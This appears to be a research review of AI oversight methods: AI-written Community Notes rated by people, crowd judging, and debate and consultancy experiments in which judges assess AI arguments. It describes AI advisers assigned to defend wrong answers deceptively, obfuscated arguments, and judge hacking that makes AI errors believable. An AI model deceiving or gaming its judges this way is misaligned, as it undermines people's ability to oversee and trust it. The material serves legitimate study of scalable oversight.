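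### AI writes the notes and people rate them

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes. This follows a proposal in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. The arrangement has become a very large trial of ordinary people judging AI-written text.

AI systems soon came to write most published Community Notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight bots were writing about 10% of notes in November 2025. By June 2026, one system run by X, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared publicly. DiResta notes that Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, which has now regained much of that power, although human raters still have to approve each note.

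The Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes that June. Its filters cut these to about 40,000, and human raters approved about 3,600. AI notes have added to coverage, since 42% of the posts with an approved note had notes only from AI. Another 30% had notes only from humans.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) examined how people judge such notes. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and X labelled them as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

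Individual raters liked the AI's notes more than the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. The gap was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Only 13% of the AI's notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes, but the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

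Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. The table shows how often they chose some of those reasons when both kinds of note were on the same post. The first two rows cover raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful, and the other rows cover raters who had some objection to it.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
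| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be chance. Raters preferred the AI's sources and tone, but there is no sign that they considered its notes more accurate. Li and Bakker did not check the notes against a ground truth, so the experiment cannot show whether raters caught the AI's factual mistakes. Independent ratings of news sites support the raters' view that the AI used better sources. Raters judged many of the AI's notes unnecessary, often because they noticed that it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

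Approval also shapes what the AI writes. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on data about which notes people had found helpful, and AI writers can publish more notes when raters approve a larger share of them. This rewards accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it. Godel's team note that nobody was trying to mislead the country fair visitors who guessed the weight of an ox in the classic demonstration of crowd wisdom, whereas people who write false stories design them to be believable. Judge hacking could make an AI's errors believable too.

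The raters' time is now the scarce resource. The R Street Institute (2026) calculated that each successful AI correction used 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each successful human one. The Community Writer saves some ratings by withdrawing notes after a few unfavourable ones. Rejected drafts can still do harm. CJR describes a proposed note that wrongly said an MSNBC video of a 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet he later deleted.

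People can also correct an AI's draft instead of just rating it. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its AI model Grok writes a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Raters found the final versions more helpful than the first drafts. Suggestions that challenged a claim were among those associated with the largest improvements.

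However, nearly half the suggestions contained nothing checkable, such as a link or a factual claim. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes appeared publicly, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes. Collaborative notes had a median of only five raters, and most people who rated a first version did not return for the second. About three quarters of the posts had no other notes, so some may also have been harder or less interesting to check. Of the contributors, 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves, so most were not novices.

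### Would a crowd catch errors in AI reasoning?

Most of these successes involved short claims that people could look up, and many repeated falsehoods that professionals had already exposed. De and colleagues cite research showing that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to check. A new technical argument may run for several pages, and readers won't find its errors explained online. A faulty step that looks sound to one reader without the relevant knowledge will probably look sound to most other such readers.

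Some of the earlier experiments support this. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, combining four people's answers helped more on the reading task than on the exam questions. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that each reader could check the story, whereas on the exam questions all four people depended on the same model and could pick up the same mistakes. In Levy and colleagues' study, the most popular answers about what had caused a model's next sentence were mostly wrong.

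A crowd's usefulness also depends on how it combines its judgments. Suppose 11 people judge each answer independently, every wrong answer is equally hard to spot, and each person has the hit rate (37.5%) and false alarm rate (about 18%) of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The crowd could reject an answer if a majority objects, or if at least four people do.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
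|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 38% | 18% | 71% |
| Majority of 11 | 19% | 1% | 79% |
| At least 4 of 11 object | 64% | 12% | 82% |

The majority beats the deference baseline of 75% because it almost never rejects a right answer, but it catches only half as many errors as one person would. A crowd that scores well can therefore be worse at oversight. Counting objections works better, because an answer is much more likely to be wrong when at least four people out of 11 doubt it, and an expert could then examine it. A system for finding an AI's errors should act on a minority's doubts, unlike Community Notes, which requires broad agreement before it displays a correction.

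These figures are optimistic, because some wrong answers are harder to spot than others. Suppose 70% of people notice each wrong answer in the easier half, and only 5% notice each one in the harder half. An individual still catches 37.5% on average. But the four-objection rule now catches only about 50%, nearly all of them from the easier half, and a larger crowd with the same proportional threshold would do no better. The remaining errors are the ones nearly everyone misses, and in a technical subject they may be the most dangerous.

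Giving people different evidence might help, for example by having them question different models or consult different sources. Copying the Community Notes algorithm would probably help less. The algorithm can separate political bias from other reasons for approval because people on the left and right tend to be wrong in opposite directions. Untrained readers of a subtle mathematical or medical argument may all be wrong in the same direction, so disagreement between groups of raters wouldn't reveal the error.

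## Does it help an untrained judge to hear two AIs argue about a hidden text?

A reader may recognise a faulty step once someone points it out, even if they would never find it alone. In a debate, a second AI, as capable as the first, has the job of pointing out such steps.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate between two AIs as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. Irving and colleagues presented this assumption as something to test, since it might hold for some questions and judges but not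 others.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

In one example, a judge asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first AI replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow a single line of argument, in which each side chooses its best reply, and doesn't need to think of the passport problem or compare every destination.

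As a mathematical example, suppose an AI says how many prime numbers there are below about a million, which the judge cannot count. The AI must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent says which. The AI then does the same for that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

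To generalise this, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a judge *H* that can carry out only short computations. With a single AI, the judge can confirm an answer to question *q* if some argument *x* proves it:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

In a debate, the AI needs an opening *x* that survives every reply *y*, because it always has a further answer *z*, and so on:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* … *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*, …)

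The first formula describes the class of problems called NP. The second, with enough rounds, describes PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistake in the final check. It also does not address how much work the honest debater must do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest debater could need an exponential number of steps in the original framework, and they designed versions that need far fewer.

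Some lies may be easier to tell than to refute. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics puzzles, run by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which the dishonest side could make a long argument with many steps. Both debaters knew the argument was wrong, but neither could say which step contained the mistake. Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### How a debate and a consultancy work

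No AI could hold such a debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested instead giving the debaters information that the judge could not see. They first tried this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. The judge identified 59% of digits from six random pixels and 89% from six pixels that the opposing debaters had chosen. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues considered the ban on faking essential, because nobody can usefully debate whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails.

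In later experiments, the hidden information was a story, and verbatim quotations took the place of pixels. Michael and colleagues' debates went as follows:

1. The judge read a question and two possible answers, and said how likely each was to be right.
2. Two debaters, who could read the whole story and had to defend opposite answers, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge asked questions or commented, and gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see.
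4. The debaters replied in turn. Steps 3 and 4 were repeated until the judge chose to stop.

Each statement could be up to 750 characters long and include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended an answer chosen at random. The adviser had twice as much space, so the judge received about as much text per round as in a debate.

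Judges earned a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability they finally gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The experimenters assigned the debaters' answers to make sure that one side was right and the other wrong. Irving and colleagues had let debaters choose their own answers, and even agree.

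### Short debates gave no gain

The judges in the first of these experiments were fairly close to the general public. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a short reading test. The workers answered questions from the QuALITY collection and had only 90 seconds to look at each story. Some saw only the story. Others also saw quotations that experienced writers had selected to support each answer, and a third group saw the quotations and the writers' arguments, with no rebuttals.

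On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, workers scored 68% with the story alone, 73% with quotations and 72% with quotations and arguments. On the other questions, quotations also helped and adding arguments did not help further. Workers learned the right answer after every question, but those who did the most questions improved by only about four points. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of respondents said they ignored the arguments, some because the arguments had misled them.

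The team then added a round of rebuttals, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired 32 judges through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes per decision and could abstain. The short debate did not measurably help even these selected judges. With quotations alone, they were right 75% of the time and wrong 18%. When they also saw arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%, a difference small enough to be chance.

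### Longer debates between people

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges could not see any of the story, but they could question the debaters and keep the debate going, so a debater who lied always risked another reply. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

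The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the comparison was confounded because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, when the mix of participants had changed. The judges' probabilities were less impressive than their verdicts. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by answering 50% and stopping immediately. When judges in debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

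These judges were mostly competitive debaters who got feedback after each session. They also took turns arguing, so they knew from experience how someone might defend a false answer. Their skill still varied, and the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates. In about a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after a change of mind, which training could probably correct. In 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Both shares come from only about 25 debates.

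When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%).

### Debates between AIs

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later, using GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each statement, and a second copy that couldn't see the story chose the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. With no help, they were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of questions.

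Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, recruited the judges by referral and vetted them for general reasoning skill. They earned $35 an hour. During a week of training, they answered 24 easier questions and saw the right answers. After the weakest left, the remaining 21 practised giving accurate probabilities in an online game. Before the main test, they each made an average of about 112 judgments in preliminary experiments, without feedback. They had no expertise in the stories, but they were much more practised than ordinary chatbot users.

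Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of these. Combining up to six judges' verdicts raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had seen a newly generated debate, so combining verdicts may have cancelled out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

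Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive AIs make judging harder. AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Extra skill helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones, but it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. There is less evidence about human judges, but they were also more accurate after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo than after debates between copies of a weaker model, either Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5. All these models had been trained to be honest, so the trend may not hold for a model that has learned to deceive or to win by rhetoric.

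Debate did not help lightly screened workers but did help practised judges. The successful experiments also used longer debates and hid the story completely, so it is unclear how much of the benefit an ordinary member of the public would get. Giving Khan and colleagues' transcripts to people with no training would test this.

### Why consultancy is a harsh comparison

A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would be right only 50% of the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case, in which training on human approval has produced a model that argues equally well for true and false answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use of AI, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But an ordinary chatbot isn't assigned an answer at random, and it is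 usually right.

How often the adviser is right makes a large difference to the judge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so the judges caught 60% of the false answers. Overall, the judges were right 74% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the judges must have wrongly rejected about 12% of the correct answers. With an adviser who is right 95% of the time, a judge who made errors at the same rates would be right about 87% of the time, and would do better to accept every answer.

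GPT-4-Turbo answered about 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly when it could read the story. Judges who heard it argue with itself were right 88% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting its direct answers. Debate is worth using only if there is reason to doubt that the model will give its best answer when asked directly.

Two variants make the comparison fairer. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one AI chooses its answer and another must oppose it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both with AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In open consultancy, the judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, they accepted slightly fewer right answers than in open consultancy but rejected many more wrong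 ones. Whether this improves overall accuracy depends on how often the first AI is right.

In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the advisers do not reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared this method with debate, again using an AI judge.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
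| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all the advantage of debate came from hearing both sides, but rebuttal mattered more on the harder ones. People may benefit less from reading a separate argument for each answer, since neither the Mechanical Turk workers nor the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study gained anything from it.

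### What a verified quotation proves

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program searched the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked exact matches in green and the rest in yellow. The judge could be sure that a green passage was in the story without trusting the debater. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

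The check does not show what a quotation means. In one of Parrish and colleagues' stories, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question was what the ship cared about most. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer was almost the same, but had the passengers going to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters would want their captives unharmed.

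The quotation is genuine, but it cannot settle the question. An opponent can point out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. If that were false, the other side could quote the passage that mentions them, so the judge in a debate can treat a missing quotation as evidence. In a consultancy, the judge cannot tell whether there is no contrary evidence or the adviser is hiding it. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, 74% of the wrong verdicts came about partly because the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

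The choice of evidence seems to matter more than the amount. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet judges did worse with consultants. The arguments around the quotations may even make judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and they did worst with arguments alone. Among human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

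### What happens without a hidden text

A judge who cannot see the story knows almost nothing about it, so any relevant passage is likely to help. On most real questions, the judge already knows something, and there may be no single text that settles the answer.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same material, but the debaters were more capable models than the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every set. When there was a hidden article, they also did better with debate than when answering alone, though they did better still when they could read the article. Without a hidden article, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over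 answering alone.

In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had similarly found that debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help Claude 2 with general exam questions. The model defending the wrong answer often gave up or admitted its mistakes, so these debates were a poor test of whether a judge can resist a convincing lie.

The judges in these comparisons were AI models, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models' training had prepared them better for answering questions than for judging debates. People may do better. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% in Carro and colleagues' debates about unfamiliar science, although those debates had no hidden text.

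## Does AI debate still help when the judge lacks knowledge or starts with a wrong belief?

The story debates created an information gap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how researchers at New York University tried to create a knowledge gap instead, by asking people who could not program to judge arguments about computer code.

### Judging code without being able to program

For each question, judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Two copies of an AI model argued in each debate, and one in each consultancy. Judges could question the models and search the web. The team reasoned that if non-programmers could reach the right answers, human experts might be able to supervise AI systems that understand things no human does.

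The five judges knew nothing about programming, but all had judged before in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. Each judged two debates and two consultancies in each of two pilots.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easier | Harder |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

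Twenty sessions of each kind are too few to show that consultancy was better. The team dropped the project mainly because the models could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions and made too many mistakes when arguing either side of harder ones. The experiment needed an AI that could exploit a non-expert's ignorance, and the high consultancy scores showed that these models rarely fooled anyone. The team therefore does not regard the pilots as evidence against debate.

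One function in the first pilot counted the sentences that began with the word "I", so it returned 0 for the input "Hello world". A consultant defending the answer 1 told the judge that the function relied on an abstract, metaphorical reading of how sentences begin. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the honest models also made mistakes on them, so a contradiction no longer reliably indicated a false answer.

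The score of 9 out of 10 is also less impressive than it looks, because the published confidence figures imply that only two of the ten consultants in the second pilot defended a wrong answer. A judge who believed every consultant would have scored 8. In the first pilot, five of the ten consultants defended a wrong answer, and the judges caught all five.

The knowledge gap was narrower than the team intended. One judge worked through a calculation step by step without help. The pilots also had no comparison group that saw only the code, so it is unclear whether the arguments helped. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a function that appears to convert a number to another base. In base 3, 8 is written as 22, but the published code produces 222 because it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. If the answer key gave the standard conversion, the two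 judges marked wrong had read the code correctly.

Judges seldom searched the web, and several made useless searches for the name of a variable, which the programmer chooses freely and which means nothing outside the program. This worried the team because a dishonest AI could in principle invent rules for the programming language that judges could catch only by checking an outside source. One judge believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. That consultant was right, but a consultant that is wrong can also keep repeating the same evidence.

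### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

A judge may also come to a debate with a firm opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The researchers took 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

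GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could read relevant sources. Each session had three rounds, during which the judge could ask questions. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
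| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

On claims about COVID-19, judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after debates than after consultancies, a statistically significant difference. The gap was 15 points for mainstream judges and just under 5 for sceptical judges, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, so the advantage on climate was presumably nearer to 4.

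The consultancy results show how much a single adviser can move people in either direction.

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When a wrong consultant opposed a judge who had begun with the right answer, only 49.3% of judges kept it. Right consultants were more persuasive, winning over 74.7% of the judges who had begun with the wrong answer. Together, these figures mean that judges rejected 37% of wrong consultants and 16% of right ones. These rates are close to the 37.5% hit rate and about 18% false alarm rate in Recchia and colleagues' first study, which used a different model and different subjects. At these rates, a judge does better than always deferring to the adviser only if the adviser is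 right less than about 70% of the time.

Debate protected right answers better than consultancy did. Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for consultancy (lower is better). Always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

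This is a fairly weak test of whether debate can overcome a wrong belief, though. Sceptical judges' first answers were almost as accurate as mainstream judges', so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would be right about a particular claim. For example, someone who trusts masks may reject a true statement about the weakness of cloth ones. The average number of sessions per person also implies that only about 51 of the 68 people judged debates. Those who did may have been more committed, although the similar starting scores suggest they were not much better informed.

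### Unfamiliar science and wrong assumptions

Carro and colleagues gave participants' starting beliefs a larger role. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as "humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound" and its opposite. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who chose correctly and incorrectly, removing some responses at random where necessary.

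Participants then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. The false statement fits the mistaken belief that supersonic aircraft do not exist, so people who held that belief had a reason to choose it.

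Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy in a consultancy, and answered again. Each person judged only one session and was told not to look anything up. Some then took part in a group discussion. At the end, one group answered a different question on the same general topic, to test whether a correction would carry over. The paper reports 507 participants, although its group sizes appear to add up to 493.

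| What participants judged | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion between people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The paper's main result is a statistically significant rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. However, the two discussion groups had done exactly the same task up to this point, and they improved less. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, so about 10 points is a better estimate of the gain from debate than the main group's 16 points.

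Hearing both sides helped people in the main group tell which answers to give up. After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who had begun wrong changed to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who had begun right changed to the wrong one (11%). Simply guessing again would also have raised the group's average score, which started below 50%, but people would then have abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. That is close to what happened in consultancy, where people heard only one adviser, and 41% of those who had begun wrong and 44% of those who had begun right changed their answer.

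Accuracy improved most among people who held the wrong general belief, rising from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% among those who held the right one. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Even if the improvement is real, people who started with the wrong belief still scored below the 50% expected from guessing after the debate.

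Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, because the group who answered a different question ended with almost the same accuracy as the main group. This evidence is weak, because that group's final accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

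### Does debate beat a single adviser?

Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement after debate but not after consultancy. This does not show that debate was significantly better than consultancy, and they report no direct test of the two for human judges. The group sizes are enough for a rough test.

Debate judges ended at 57.6%, 9 points above the comparison group's 48.8%. A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Debate judges also started lower, so the difference in how much each group changed is larger, at 19 points. That difference would arise by chance about 3% of the time, without adjusting for the many other comparisons in the paper. Including the two discussion groups' first verdicts reduces it to 13 points, which would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

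The experiment therefore provides some evidence for debate, but it is not conclusive. The better evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who did compare the two procedures directly and had far more sessions, though from fewer people. In both studies, the consultant was wrong about half the time, so neither shows that debate would beat an ordinary AI adviser.

### Why 58% is weak oversight

Judges in the main group were right 58% of the time, only 8 points better than guessing between two answers, and the false side still won 42% of debates. Because the group had only 92 people, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 47% and 68%, so it may not have done better than guessing. The larger group of 324 clearly beat chance, but only by 9 points.

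The judges would also have been right far more often if they had accepted an AI's answers instead of relying on the debates. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the one that argued both sides, answered about 85% of these questions correctly before seeing any debate.

A judge's confidence can help to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. After a debate, 74% of the people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right. Raising the threshold to 85 kept only 28% of the verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75%. Someone could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, but about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong. After a consultancy, in which the judge talks to one adviser, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly, so a judge who feels surer has not necessarily learned anything.

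These judges had difficulty partly because they could not check a disputed fact. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side mentioned Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that does not exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but one who has not can only decide whom to believe, as with Irving and colleagues' hidden coin.

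The questions may also have lowered accuracy. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a specialist could reasonably dispute. The questions also test facts more than reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the results can show about long, complicated arguments, where people would need oversight most.

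### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same question, and took the majority of each group's individual answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's answers raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%.

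Most of that improvement came from the debate. The researchers drew these groups from 324 people who were individually right 59% of the time, so voting added about 4 points. Condorcet's theorem predicts almost exactly this gain for three independent judges of that ability. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is even less certain, because it amounts to two more correct groups out of 72.

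Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked online for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Before talking, 80 of the 127 participants were right, and afterwards 79 were, because seven had changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

In the other version, each person talked with two AI models, one assigned to each answer, without knowing they were AIs. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a change of three people, and confidence rose again. In both versions, people may have had too little new information to exchange. Members of a group had all read about the same question, most knew little about the subject, and nobody was allowed to look anything up.

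### When a critic can help

Debate seems to help in some experiments and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose a condition that may explain why. They used AI models as both debaters and judges. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

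They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1. For each type of answer, right and wrong, F1 combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 61% of answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

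Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, although one of those gains fell to 7 points under simpler instructions. It made no difference for the other two pairs. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers than under consultancy and rejected about as many right ones.

The successful pairs differed from the others in two ways: the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw the answer alone, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In these pairs, judges who reached a correct verdict had almost always done some checking themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the share who checked fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

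In one successful case, a program was supposed to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, to meet a given total. The total is the sum of the sizes of all the branches, counting the whole tree and each single point at the end of a branch. The program accepted some totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with *n* points must have a total of at least 2*n* − 1, so three points need a total of at least 5, yet the program would accept 3. The judge could check this small claim without solving the whole problem. It worked through the three-point case and rejected the program.

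Elasky and colleagues describe a failed case in an early version of a post about the work. The critic correctly noticed that a program went wrong when its input was 0. The judge drew up a table that appeared to test this input, but the table relied on a special rule for 0 that was not in the program. The judge then dismissed the criticism with high confidence, without checking it against the code.

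The condition is still a hypothesis. The experiment used five pairs of models, and each pair met either both requirements or neither, so it cannot show whether one would be enough alone. An expanded version of the post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), also reports that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. Recall for one successful judge fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for everyone, which could explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, the critic's ability would be the main requirement, and it would be unclear how much the judge's checking contributes.

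In new results on mathematics, with one pair of models, a judge scored 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy. But a judge who saw only the proposed answer also scored 0.75, so debate avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided defence without improving on the answer alone.

### Do human judges fit the same pattern?

Elasky and colleagues warn that their test is not directly comparable to the human experiments. Their critic chose its own side, so its opinion was itself evidence, and a judge could become more accurate just by copying it. In the human debates, the experimenters assigned one debater to each answer, so the debaters' disagreement gave the judge no information about which answer was right. One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic free to agree is more like an assistant for marking answers than an adversarial debater.

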